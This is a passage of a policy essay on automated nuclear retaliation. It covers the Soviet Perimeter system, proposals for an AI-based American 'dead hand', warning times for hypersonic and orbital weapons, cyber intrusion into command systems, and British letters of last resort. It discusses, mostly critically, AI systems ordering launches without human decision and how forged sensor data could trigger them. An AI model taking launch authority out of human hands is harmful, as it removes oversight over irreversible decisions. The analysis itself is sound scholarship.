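The rest of the design fits this explanation much less well, because a government that feared its officers would refuse to fire would hardly have left the final decision to a handful of them. Thompson notes that the person in charge of the bunker might have been a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old fresh from a military academy. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

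There is better evidence that Soviet leaders feared the opposite, that an officer would fire without permission. Podvig reports that the designers of the command system wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Even the supreme commander could not order a first strike alone. If there was no warning of attack, the system would transmit a launch order only if staff at the central command post created the warning by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

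The United States dealt with the same danger by giving more officers authority to retaliate. Blair saw this as the American counterpart to Perimeter, with less reliance on equipment and more on people who could order a launch. Soviet leaders so worried about unauthorized launches would have found that hard to accept. Perimeter's sensors let them withhold that authority until there had been nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow was lost. If that was the reasoning, McGuire is right that distrust mattered, but the automated checks were meant mainly to restrain the officers in the bunker.

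### Giving leaders a reason to wait

Yarynich's explanation was that Perimeter made Soviet leaders less likely to fire on a false alarm. If radar shows what might be incoming missiles, leaders without a backup may think they have to fire within minutes or lose the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, they can wait to see whether anything explodes. They can switch the system off if the radar was wrong, and if a real attack kills them, the officers in the bunker can still retaliate. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

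A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let r be the probability that a warning is real. Assume that firing at once guarantees retaliation, but starts a nuclear war by mistake if the warning is false, at a cost C. Waiting avoids that mistake, but if the attack is real, the country then retaliates only with probability p. If a leader puts a value V on retaliating, firing at once looks better when

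r × (1 − p) × V > (1 − r) × C

which is the same as r > C/(C + (1 − p) × V).

A reckless leader might think that failing to retaliate was as bad as starting a war by mistake, so C = V. If p is 10 per cent, this leader fires once the warning seems more than 53 per cent likely to be real. If a backup raises p to 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. A leader who thought a mistaken war was ten times as bad as failing to retaliate would need to be 92 per cent sure the warning was real without the backup, and 98 per cent sure with it.

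The argument is sound, but it does not require a machine. Leaders have the same reason to wait if they are confident that retaliation will still be possible after they are dead, whether because submarines can receive orders for weeks after the attack or because a general elsewhere has authority to fire.

It is also unclear how much Perimeter changed in practice. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were insiders who described the system more than 20 years later, and neither gave an example of a leader switching it on and waiting. Perimeter went on duty too late for the false alarm of September 1983. Podvig's account suggests that leaders already had less reason to hurry than Yarynich implied, because the normal Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. The 2001 chapter, by contrast, describes launch on warning as one of the main Soviet options, which would have given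 Perimeter a larger role in preventing hasty decisions.

Not everyone in the Russian military seems to have found Perimeter reassuring. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have to give up retaliation and plan to strike pre-emptively. Perimeter is a backup in case the leaders are killed, so it offers little comfort to a general who expects the missiles to be destroyed too.

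Switching the system on is also risky. The preliminary command removes the safeguard that stops missiles from firing in peacetime, and leaders would issue it during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Blair thought that nobody could know how likely Perimeter was to launch by accident, but that the risk clearly rose in a crisis.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to tell anyone, which defeats its purpose. Belyakov's 1985 paper proposed activating the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary", which would have avoided that mistake. But the Soviet Union kept the real Perimeter secret. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the Reagan administration, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led Soviet arms negotiators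 at the time.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although the United States had told it about Looking Glass, an airborne command post that did a similar job. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to fear that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter. If the system's main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, only they needed to know about it. Yet Yarynich, who also valued it as a deterrent, told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity". Podvig doubts that an explanation would have persuaded Washington anyway. Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

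Because Perimeter was secret, it added little or nothing to deterrence in its first years. The United States did not attack in those years, but this is weak evidence that the Soviet Union could have done without the system, since the United States was not planning to attack. The secrecy would have mattered most if an American president had come to believe that destroying Moscow would prevent retaliation. A president who did not know about Perimeter could not have been deterred by it, although it could still have launched the missiles after the attack.

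## Do hypersonic weapons leave too little time for a human decision?

A weapon that arrives within minutes could kill a country's leaders before they can flee or give an order. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), the best-known recent proposal for automated retaliation by the United States, is based on this danger. Lowther and McGiffin both taught nuclear strategy to Air Force officers, and Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, published the article.

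### The case for an American dead hand

Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Lowther and McGiffin put the warning time at about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine. The United States coped with each reduction in warning time by building better sensors and communications, but Lowther and McGiffin feared it could not cope with the next one. Rich Moore, an engineer at RAND, had said of hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly under power at five times the speed of sound or more, that "you may have six minutes" between launch and impact.

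They also worried about hypersonic gliders, which a rocket lifts and releases to glide to their targets at up to about Mach 20, and about stealthy cruise missiles already in Russian service. The cruise missiles fly low, take indirect routes and are hard to detect on radar. One Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container.

Lowther and McGiffin saw four ways out:

1. Build a much stronger second strike, so that the United States could absorb an attack and then decide.
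2. Improve intelligence about enemy preparations, and strike first when an attack looks imminent.
3. Place American missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts, so that its leaders have just as little time. The shared danger might then produce arms control, as they thought it had with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.
4. Build a command system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick a response and order it.

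Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, but Lowther and McGiffin's system would choose a response based on its own assessment of "the inbound threat". It could therefore launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, without a person making the decision.

They were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They wrote that whether the country built such a system was "not our primary concern", and they admitted that an AI can't learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a program can with the board game Go.

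Their treatment of a stronger second strike is the weakest part of the article. They thought strengthening it would require radically changing a ten-year, $494 billion modernisation plan, chiefly by moving land-based missiles from silos to trucks and trains. They said almost nothing about American missile submarines, which already do what they wanted the trucks and trains to do. Trucks are also an odd response to hypersonic weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes John Hyten, former head of US Strategic Command, recommending hypersonic weapons for hitting urgent targets, and gives road-mobile missiles as an example of such targets.

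Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on a second strike means accepting many American deaths and possibly the loss of the leadership. But an AI that launches missiles does not stop the incoming ones, so the same people would die if deterrence failed. The AI could launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed, but that is a much smaller benefit than preventing those deaths.

### How fast a glider really is

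In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied a month later that the new Russian weapons had barely changed the strategic situation. Russia's glider, Avangard, was slower than an ordinary missile on a long flight, so it would give leaders more time. O'Brien thought Russia wanted these weapons to get past American missile defences, as President Putin had said publicly.

The claim about speed is partly right. A ballistic warhead climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth before falling to its target. A glider stays low and takes a shorter path, but air resistance slows it all the way. In steady flight its deceleration is roughly

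a = g(1 − v²/gr) / (L/D)

where v is its speed, g is gravity, r is its distance from the centre of the Earth, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, used an L/D of 2.6, from flight tests of an American glider called HTV-2. At 6 km a second, such a glider loses about 1.6 metres a second every second, and it loses speed faster as it slows. After 6,000 km it is going half as fast.

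In their model, the glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km a second. With those values, the equation gives the total flight time for any distance. The other times in the table are for an attack on Washington from Vypolzovo, the closest Russian intercontinental missile base, and come from Wright and Fetter's *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026).

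| Weapon | Time to fly 7,500 km |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, normal path | About 30 minutes |
| Glider | About 24 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, low path | About 21 minutes |
| Warhead in a very low orbit | About 18.5 minutes |

The rockets differ, so the smaller gaps mean little, but Tracy and Wright's full simulation also showed the glider to be slower than a ballistic missile on a low path and modestly faster than one on a normal path. O'Brien's claim therefore fails at this distance if the comparison is with a normal path. It may hold at the longest ranges. Over 10,000 km, the equation gives about 36 minutes for the glider, while *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) gives about 35 for a ballistic missile.

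Breaking Defense (2021) fairly objected that HTV-2 last flew in 2011 and that newer gliders may perform better. But even a glider that started its glide at 7 km a second and never slowed down, which is impossible, would need about 21 minutes to cover the 7,500 km. Ballistic missiles already posed the threat of a 21-minute attack decades ago.

Gliders are also easy for satellites to see. Their rocket launches are as bright as any other, and friction heats the gliders to well over 1,000°C. Tracy and Wright calculated that American satellites of a 1970s design could track a glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for nearly the whole glide. By the time the glider was too cool for satellites to detect, it could turn only about 200 km to either side, leaving a possible target area the size of Pennsylvania.

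A glider flies low, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar until it is a few hundred kilometres away, perhaps two minutes before impact. Radar detects warheads on a normal path about 20 minutes before they land. Wright and Fetter explain that American doctrine allows silo missiles to launch on warning only if both satellites and radar have detected the attack. A glider attack on the silos might therefore destroy the missiles before anyone was allowed to fire them, even though satellites had observed it for most of its flight. This is a better argument for Lowther and McGiffin's worry than the glider's speed.

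Russia put its Avangard hypersonic glider on duty in December 2019. China's DF-17, another glider in service, lacks the range to reach the continental United States from China.

### What can arrive in six minutes

Moore's six minutes depends more on distance than on speed. At high altitude, Mach 5 is about 1.5 km a second, so a missile at that speed covers 540 km in six minutes. To hit Washington that quickly, a submarine, ship or aircraft would have to fire it from within about 350 km of the American coast. The missile couldn't reach much else that matters to a nuclear war in that time. Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha is about 1,300 km from the nearest sea, which is over 14 minutes away at that speed. The silos are at least 900 km inland, so reaching them would take at least ten minutes.

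Hypersonic cruise missiles are slow by the standards of nuclear missiles. Wright and Tracy (2024) found in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* that their fuel limits them to low hypersonic speeds, so they take longer than hypersonic gliders over the same distance and defences near the target can shoot them down. In 2005 an American submarine-launched Trident missile reportedly flew 2,200 km on a low path in 11 to 12 minutes, while a Mach 5 cruise missile would need 24 minutes to cover that distance.

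Russia's Tsirkon, a ship-launched missile in service since 2023, may do better. Putin has claimed a speed of about Mach 9 and a range of just over 1,000 km. If those figures are accurate, the ship could fire from much further out to sea, but Omaha and most of the silos would still be out of range.

O'Brien pointed out that Washington has been vulnerable to cruise missiles from offshore for decades. During the Cold War, dozens of Soviet attack submarines might have carried them, and the United States responded by spreading its leaders and command posts over many sites. Most of those missiles were slower than sound. One would take over half an hour to fly 540 km, but it might give less warning than a Mach 5 missile because it might go unnoticed until it exploded. Lowther and McGiffin were right to include stealthy missiles in the threat, but the computer they propose couldn't respond to a missile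 that its sensors had missed.

The more exotic Russian weapons are slower still. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, probably flies much like an ordinary one and differs only in range, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026). Russia announced in October 2025 that the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports. O'Brien doubted that it could get close enough to Washington to kill anyone in government, and it can't reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska.

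### A warhead disguised as a satellite

Wright and Fetter describe a more worrying way to attack with a few minutes' warning. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes one orbit. The Soviet Union had one in service from 1968 until the early 1980s, and in 2021 China tested something that resembled one.

If an attacker launches warheads openly on a missile, satellites identify the launch at once, and the president has about 10 minutes instead of 20 between the first alert and impact. But the attacker could use a civilian rocket and copy an earlier satellite launch, so the first sign of an attack would be the engine burn that brings the warheads down.

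Wright and Fetter worked through examples based on real launches. A rocket like one that China used in 2026 could carry ten or eleven weapons, enough for two on each of five targets: the White House, the Pentagon, the presidential aircraft at Andrews air base, the Raven Rock bunker and Strategic Command. The warheads would land seven to eight minutes after the first burn. With two rockets launched hours apart, the warning would fall to about three to five minutes. Unlike Moore's cruise missile, this attack could destroy Omaha and Washington together.

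The attacker would run large risks. Countries usually announce space launches two or three days ahead, so an unannounced one in a crisis would look suspicious. The warheads would absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat as on a normal path, and a careful government would want to test them first. The United States would probably see the tests. Wright and Fetter think a government would try the attack only if it already expected an American nuclear strike. Such a government would also be the hardest to deter, so the danger is remote but real. But they note that most of the American arsenal would survive the attack.

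### Six minutes and thirty minutes

Wright and Fetter also use Bruce Blair's work to give a timeline of Washington's response to an ordinary 30-minute attack. Satellites detect the launch after a minute. Warning teams report their confidence by minute 4, and the president is told between minutes 4 and 9. Radar confirms the attack at about minute 10. The president then has until about minute 17 to deliberate, which leaves 13 minutes to send the order and launch.

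Even in the slow case, the president has only about seven minutes to choose. Presidents have had about that long all along if they want to fire before the warheads land, though Lowther and McGiffin treated it as new when they wrote that a president might have "at most, six minutes to make a decision." In an attack that takes six minutes from launch to impact, the president might hear of it at minute 4 and would have no real chance to decide.

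The table compares that 30-minute attack with a Mach 5 cruise missile fired from close to the coast.

| | Before impact at 30 minutes | Before impact at 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | President decides and crews launch, or the missiles stay and take the attack | Out of range |
| Bombers | Crews must already be on alert, then take off | Louisiana base in range; other main bases too far inland |
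| Leaders | Leave Washington or give an order | Must already be somewhere else |
| Aircraft that relay orders to submarines | Take off from Oklahoma | Just out of range, about 8 minutes from the Gulf of Mexico |
| Submarines at sea | Nothing | Nothing |

American bombers have not been on constant alert since 1991, so on an ordinary day most would also be lost in a 30-minute attack. Any aircraft on the ground that relay orders to submarines would also have to take off before the missiles arrived, although the submarines themselves face no such time limit.

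An attacker that wants to destroy both the leaders and the silos also faces a timing problem. If it fires a six-minute missile at Washington and 30-minute missiles at the silos at the same moment, Washington is destroyed at minute 6, and any survivor with authority has 24 minutes to launch the silo missiles. If it delays the shot at Washington so that everything lands together, the president gets nearly the full 30 minutes' warning. Firing at the silos from submarines, with a 15-minute flight, could narrow the gap to an uncomfortably short nine minutes, but the submarines would have to come closer to American defences.

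### What the machine would need to be quick for

Lowther replied in October 2019 that the title had been a provocation and that critics had turned the argument into "a straw man". Lowther still expected the president to choose responses before any attack, changing the order of events from detect, decide and direct to decide, detect and direct. Lowther argued that it was unfair to demand a perfect AI when people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of safeguards could protect against its errors as they do against human ones. Lowther rejected the view that the new weapons posed no serious threat to American forces, but gave no flight times and did not answer O'Brien's point about submarines at sea.

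Lowther's proposal for an automated system is still cited. Schwartz and Horowitz mentioned it in War on the Rocks in August 2026, and Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes it, while noting that only a minority is discussing the idea. Concern about the lack of time is much more widely shared than support for automation. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) warns that AI and hypersonic weapons are shortening the time for decisions. U.S. Strategic Command cites urgent situations as a reason to develop AI tools to help leaders. Bergin, an officer whose research appears in Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, fears that new weapons could endanger even submarines, and recommends hardening, deception and separate command networks for conventional forces.

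A shortage of time is a reason to automate only if the aim is to fire the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A government willing to ride out an attack can give up that aim and rely on its submarines. Retaliation after the leaders are dead does not need to be fast. A machine or a surviving general could take a day to order it, because the submarines can wait.

Even if submarines can wait to retaliate, an attack could still kill the leaders who would give the order. There are simpler ways to address this than automating retaliation. Wright and Fetter suggest moving a presidential successor to a safe place in a crisis and briefing that person on the options in advance. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, sealed letters for submarine captains like Britain's, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that a president could stay aloft longer. Most of these measures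 have to be in place before an attack, and Wright and Fetter warn that fear of a sudden strike could instead lead governments to decide faster, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

A government that insists on launching its silo missiles under attack does lose time when radar detects a glider late. A machine could fire the missiles sooner than a president could. But until the last couple of minutes it would have to act on satellite data alone, which the United States does not accept as sufficient grounds for a human to launch.

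## Do cyberattacks on command systems favour automation?

A cyberattack could stop leaders' launch orders from reaching their submarines without killing anybody or destroying any weapons or transmitters. A machine that could order retaliation without hearing from the leaders might then look like a sensible backup.

### Blocked orders and false ones

An intrusion into a command system could block a real launch order or hide a real attack, so that the country fails to retaliate when its leaders want it to. It could also produce a false warning or a false order, so that the country fires when nobody has attacked it. Automation might help with some blocked orders, but it makes false warnings more dangerous.

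The ideas of blocking an enemy's communications and sending its forces false commands predate modern hacking. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes Canopy Wing, a secret American Cold War programme. An East German intelligence officer reportedly obtained papers on the programme. According to those papers, it included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

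Blocking the order lowers T, the chance that it gets through, but usually only for a time. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a blinded country would eventually see again and, expecting an attack, would rush to restore its ability to launch. The intruder would therefore have to use its one opportunity to destroy the weapons. That might work against silos, whose positions are known. It works badly against submarines, because the attacker can't use the outage to sink boats it hasn't found, and a command system that recovers after three days can still order them to fire.

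In the earlier example, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. With the other links at their baseline values, an attacker would have to be more than 97 per cent sure before striking that its intrusion would block every order for as long as the submarines could wait. Lindsay emphasises in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that gaining hidden control of a command system is extremely difficult. Keeping that control for weeks while the victim searches for the fault would be even harder.

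The damage an intruder could do also depends on how the network is built. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) borrows a result from network theory: a network with many small nodes and many paths between them keeps working after losing many nodes, while one with a few large hubs can collapse when a single hub fails. American missile warning once relied on a few satellites but now draws on many sensors, so corrupting one achieves little because its data will conflict with data from the others.

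But the data from all these sensors goes to a small number of processing centres, which are much more tempting targets than the sensors. There are also few command posts, because a state wants few people to be able to order a launch. Schneider thinks command posts are the hardest part of the system to penetrate and the most dangerous to lose.

An attack on a processing centre's electricity or cooling would probably not disrupt it for long, since the centre should have backups. Schneider worries more about an intruder who leaves the centre running and alters its data. Officers might then believe something false, or discover the tampering and stop trusting anything on their screens. As the software becomes more complex and its operators understand it less, even a small alteration could have this effect. Schneider considers attacks on data both the most likely and the most dangerous.

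### How secure is the American system?

Outsiders can't say how well the American command system would hold up under cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that it consists of about 250 separate systems. Its links with conventional forces and commercial networks give intruders more ways in. The law requires the Pentagon to assess the system's resistance to cyberattack every year. Congress also ordered an independent "failsafe review" of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

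Most of the findings are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which covers the period after a nuclear attack, is classified, and the office offers no redacted version. The office's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit in January 2026 of whether the Pentagon is doing enough about cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the public summary of an earlier audit, from 2015, which reported that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain."

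### Why an intruder keeps quiet

A country can show its enemies a nuclear missile without making it much less dangerous, because there is so little defence against it. It can't do the same with a cyber weapon, because describing an intrusion in enough detail to be believed lets the victim find and repair the flaw, and a threat without details sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it relied on within weeks of its discovery.

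Gartzke and Lindsay argue that what they call the cyber commitment problem is especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Suppose country A has secretly disabled country B's ability to launch. B still believes in its deterrent, so it takes risks it would avoid if it knew the truth. A knows it has the advantage and sees no reason to back down, but can't tell B why without losing it. Each side then expects the other to give way.

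Their analysis of such a crisis depends on whether there really is an intrusion, whether the victim detects one, and whether the victim can repair the damage:

| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Victim detects an intrusion but can't repair it | Rival can bluff, or victim fires early | Rival can coerce, or victim fires early |
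| Victim detects and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

A state can detect an intrusion that never happened, because detection systems produce false alarms and a rival might deliberately cause one. Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can probably get into the weak state's command system and the weak state may not notice.

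This argument is theoretical, with few cases to support it, because governments hide both their intrusions and their defences. It also depends on the intrusion disarming the victim, which is hardest to do against a country with submarines at sea and several ways of communicating with them.

The theory doesn't clearly favour automation. In the most dangerous case, B has noticed nothing wrong, so it has no reason to build a machine. If B has already built one and kept it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, A will not take it into account. Announcing the machine might make A doubt that its intrusion was enough, but it would also reveal what A needs to penetrate next.

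### A wargame about hacked command systems

The best evidence on how people react to such intrusions comes from a wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It involved 580 players in 115 teams. Sessions ran from May 2018 to May 2020 in places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Norway, Argentina and Bangkok. The players included students and a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

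Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Both countries could deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers gave some teams, chosen at random, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also told some teams, again chosen at random, that the neighbour had such a weapon against them and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Some teams were in both positions and some in neither.

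| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used a cyberattack on nuclear command (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had it and was vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row below | None |
| Neither | 28% | See above | None |

In the game, vulnerable teams without a cyber weapon of their own never used their nuclear weapons early, although many strategists had predicted that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would do so. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of the players in those teams said this vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their weapons would fire at all.

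Having the cyber weapon was more dangerous than being vulnerable to one. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyberattack, including 19 that combined it with other attacks such as air strikes. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyberattacks is the greatest danger. This makes the 97 per cent requirement less reassuring, because an attacker could feel that certain and be wrong.

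### What the vulnerable teams did instead

Many vulnerable teams turned to predelegation or even automation so that they could retaliate without their command system, though Schneider and colleagues report only "many teams" and give no count. They quote four such plans. One team would emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would disconnect its command system and make it autonomous. A third authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. The fourth would announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

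The third plan would have answered a hacking operation with nuclear weapons. The fourth would have used submarines, which can safely wait for weeks, to threaten retaliation for losing a conventional war. Schneider and colleagues warn that such arrangements make accidental or inadvertent nuclear war more likely, and recommend command systems with fewer central hubs and more paths between their parts.

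The teams that chose automation had to think of it themselves, because the form they filled in, which *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reproduces, listed 16 possible actions but neither predelegation nor automation. This makes it more striking that the idea came up repeatedly in a game where the country had nuclear weapons at sea. Other teams may have considered automation without writing it down, so even a careful count of the plans would be a poor estimate of how many teams found it attractive.

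A wargame like this can show what people consider under pressure and how they explain their choices to one another. Random assignment also makes it reasonable to attribute differences between the groups to the cyber weapons. The game can't show how often real leaders would automate, because the players played through an imaginary crisis for about three hours and faced no consequences. It also can't show whether automation would deter, because no opposing team reacted to the plans. The numbers are also small, as only about nine teams (9 per cent) used nuclear weapons in the second scenario.

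The players also had to assume that a single cyberattack could probably shut down all nuclear launches. Schneider and colleagues made the attack that severe on purpose, and accept that it is unlikely unless a country has a highly centralized command system with very few backups. A real government could ask which links had failed and how long repairs would take.

### The same attack against a machine

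Automation isn't necessarily a good remedy for a command system that can be hacked. Blocking or destroying the transmitters would stop a machine's order as well as a person's. If an intruder alters the sensor data to hide a real attack, the machine will do nothing, whereas officers might still learn of the attack by telephone or from the news.

Automation would help if a cyberattack cut the leaders off from a command post that could still reach the weapons. But the automated system would have to judge whether the leaders' silence meant they were dead, and a cyberattack can silence them while they are still alive. Even without a physical attack, an intruder or a badly timed software fault could have cut the links that Perimeter tested, though a launch would also have required false sensor readings and a decision by the officers in the bunker.

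A machine would also be easier to deceive than a chain of people in one important respect. An intruder trying to trigger a launch through the American system would have to forge an order with valid codes, which at least two members of a submarine's crew would check. With an automated system, the intruder would only have to fake evidence of an attack. The machine would then issue a genuine order with valid codes, and the crew would have no technical reason to doubt it.

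People can be fooled too, and an officer who no longer trusts the screens might panic. But Schneider notes that so far, in wargames and in Cold War false alarms, people have tended to be very cautious about nuclear warnings. If a screen shows that a bomb has destroyed an air base, an officer can call the base to check.

An automated system could require both satellites and radar to detect an attack before it fired, as American doctrine already does for launch on warning. This safeguard would stop an intruder who had corrupted only one of the two sources, but not one who had corrupted the centre that combines their data.

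Lowther and McGiffin's proposed AI-based system would be particularly exposed to cyberattack because it would combine detection and response in something close to the kind of hub Schneider considers most vulnerable to altered data.

### Isolated, simple hardware

A defender of automation can reply that the machine doesn't have to connect to anything an intruder can reach. It could have its own seismic and radiation sensors, fixed rules that engineers can check line by line, and a dedicated cable to a protected transmitter. Such a machine would be much harder to hack than a modern command network.

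Some evidence suggests that simple equipment is safer from cyberattack. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, which covers a Government Accountability Office report, says that officials judged current American warheads to contain little vulnerable computing because they are old. Warheads that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. However, the officials were discussing the warheads, not the networks that carry launch orders. Old equipment also breaks down. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2015 that the risk to the command system was rising as key parts aged.

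A machine designed to retaliate only after a country's leaders are dead cannot be completely isolated, because it needs a way to detect whether they are alive and they need a way to switch it off. An intruder could exploit either link. Removing the links would make the machine harder to hack, but it would also make it harder to stop during a false alarm.

Officers could use the isolated equipment just as well. Schneider recommends that countries distribute their networks and prepare to operate by hand, so that a damaged system slows down instead of failing altogether. A simple radio, separate sensors and a few people with authority to fire would give the attacker a second system to defeat and leave the decision with humans.

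Suppose an attacker is 98 per cent sure that it can block the main command system. With the other links at their baseline values, it expects a 1.4 per cent chance of retaliation, which is too low to deter it. The defender then adds a separate backup on simple hardware, which the attacker thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of blocking. If the two intrusions succeed or fail independently, the chance of retaliation rises to about 15 per cent if officers run the backup and about 17 per cent if a machine does. Automation therefore adds only about two percentage points, and nearly all of the gain comes from the separate hardware.

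## Could officers with delegated authority do what a machine would?

If an attack kills a country's leaders, a surviving officer could order retaliation instead of a machine. Britain leaves instructions for the commanders of its missile submarines, and American presidents in the Cold War gave senior officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Both arrangements leave the decision to a person, though they also carry risks.

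### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), which appeared as Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July, calls this one of a prime minister's least-known but most important duties. The letters are identical, and each boat keeps its copy in a safe inside another safe. As far as Forces News knows, a letter can say one of four things:

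- Retaliate.
- Do not retaliate.
- Use your own judgement.
- Put the submarine under American or Australian command, if possible.

This list is unofficial. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* adds that a prime minister can combine the options. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence told a freedom-of-information requester it held no information on the options. That may be because the Cabinet Office, not the ministry, briefs new prime ministers on the choice.

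The fullest public account is *United Kingdom* (2019) by Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for policy on the British command system. He explains that only the prime minister can order a launch, but that in a crisis the prime minister can name "nuclear deputies" to take over if the prime minister dies. The letters of last resort are for an attack that has killed the deputies too and damaged the command system so badly that an order might not get through. Thin Pinstriped Line's *the bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters are much less important than people assume, and the number of things that must fail before they are used supports that view.

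A commander who suspects such an attack must complete a long series of secret steps before opening the letter. The most famous reported check is whether BBC Radio 4's long-wave broadcast has gone off the air (Naval Gazing, 2026). The War Zone also reports a rumour that the commander must wait a few days.

British submarines have no permissive action links, the locks that would require a code from shore. Such a lock would make the letters useless, because the people with the code would be dead. Gower infers that each boat sails with everything it needs to fire at a wide range of possible enemies. Preventing an unauthorised launch therefore depends on the people aboard and their procedures. Two officers, neither of them the commander, have to authenticate an ordinary firing order.

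The letters can work even if A (the chance that someone with authority survives) and T (the chance that an order gets through) are both zero. Suppose the boat has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and its commander has an 80 per cent chance of correctly concluding that the government is gone. If the attacker thinks the four options are equally likely, and the crew would obey, the chance that an explicit order to retaliate takes effect is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 19 per cent. If the attacker thinks only one prime minister in 20 would order retaliation, the chance is 3.8 per cent, still above the 2 per cent threshold in the earlier example.

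Letters of last resort also offer a way around Kavka's paradox about decent leaders and terrible threats. A prime minister can write "do not retaliate" and still deter an attack, because nobody else knows what the letter says. A government would find it harder to bluff with a machine that secretly did nothing, because its engineers would know. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, James Callaghan, who held office in the late 1970s, is the only former prime minister to have discussed the choice. He favoured retaliation, reluctantly and only as a last resort.

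However, the instructions can be out of date. Naval Gazing recounts that Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 to learn that a submarine already on patrol would carry the letter of his predecessor, John Major.

### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States gave the decision to more senior officers. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains a partly censored text of the rules. The officers covered included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Commanders held the authority only until they could reach the president or a successor.

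What a commander could do depended on the attack, as documents from the National Security Archive show:

| Situation | Authority |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or a submarine about to fire on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
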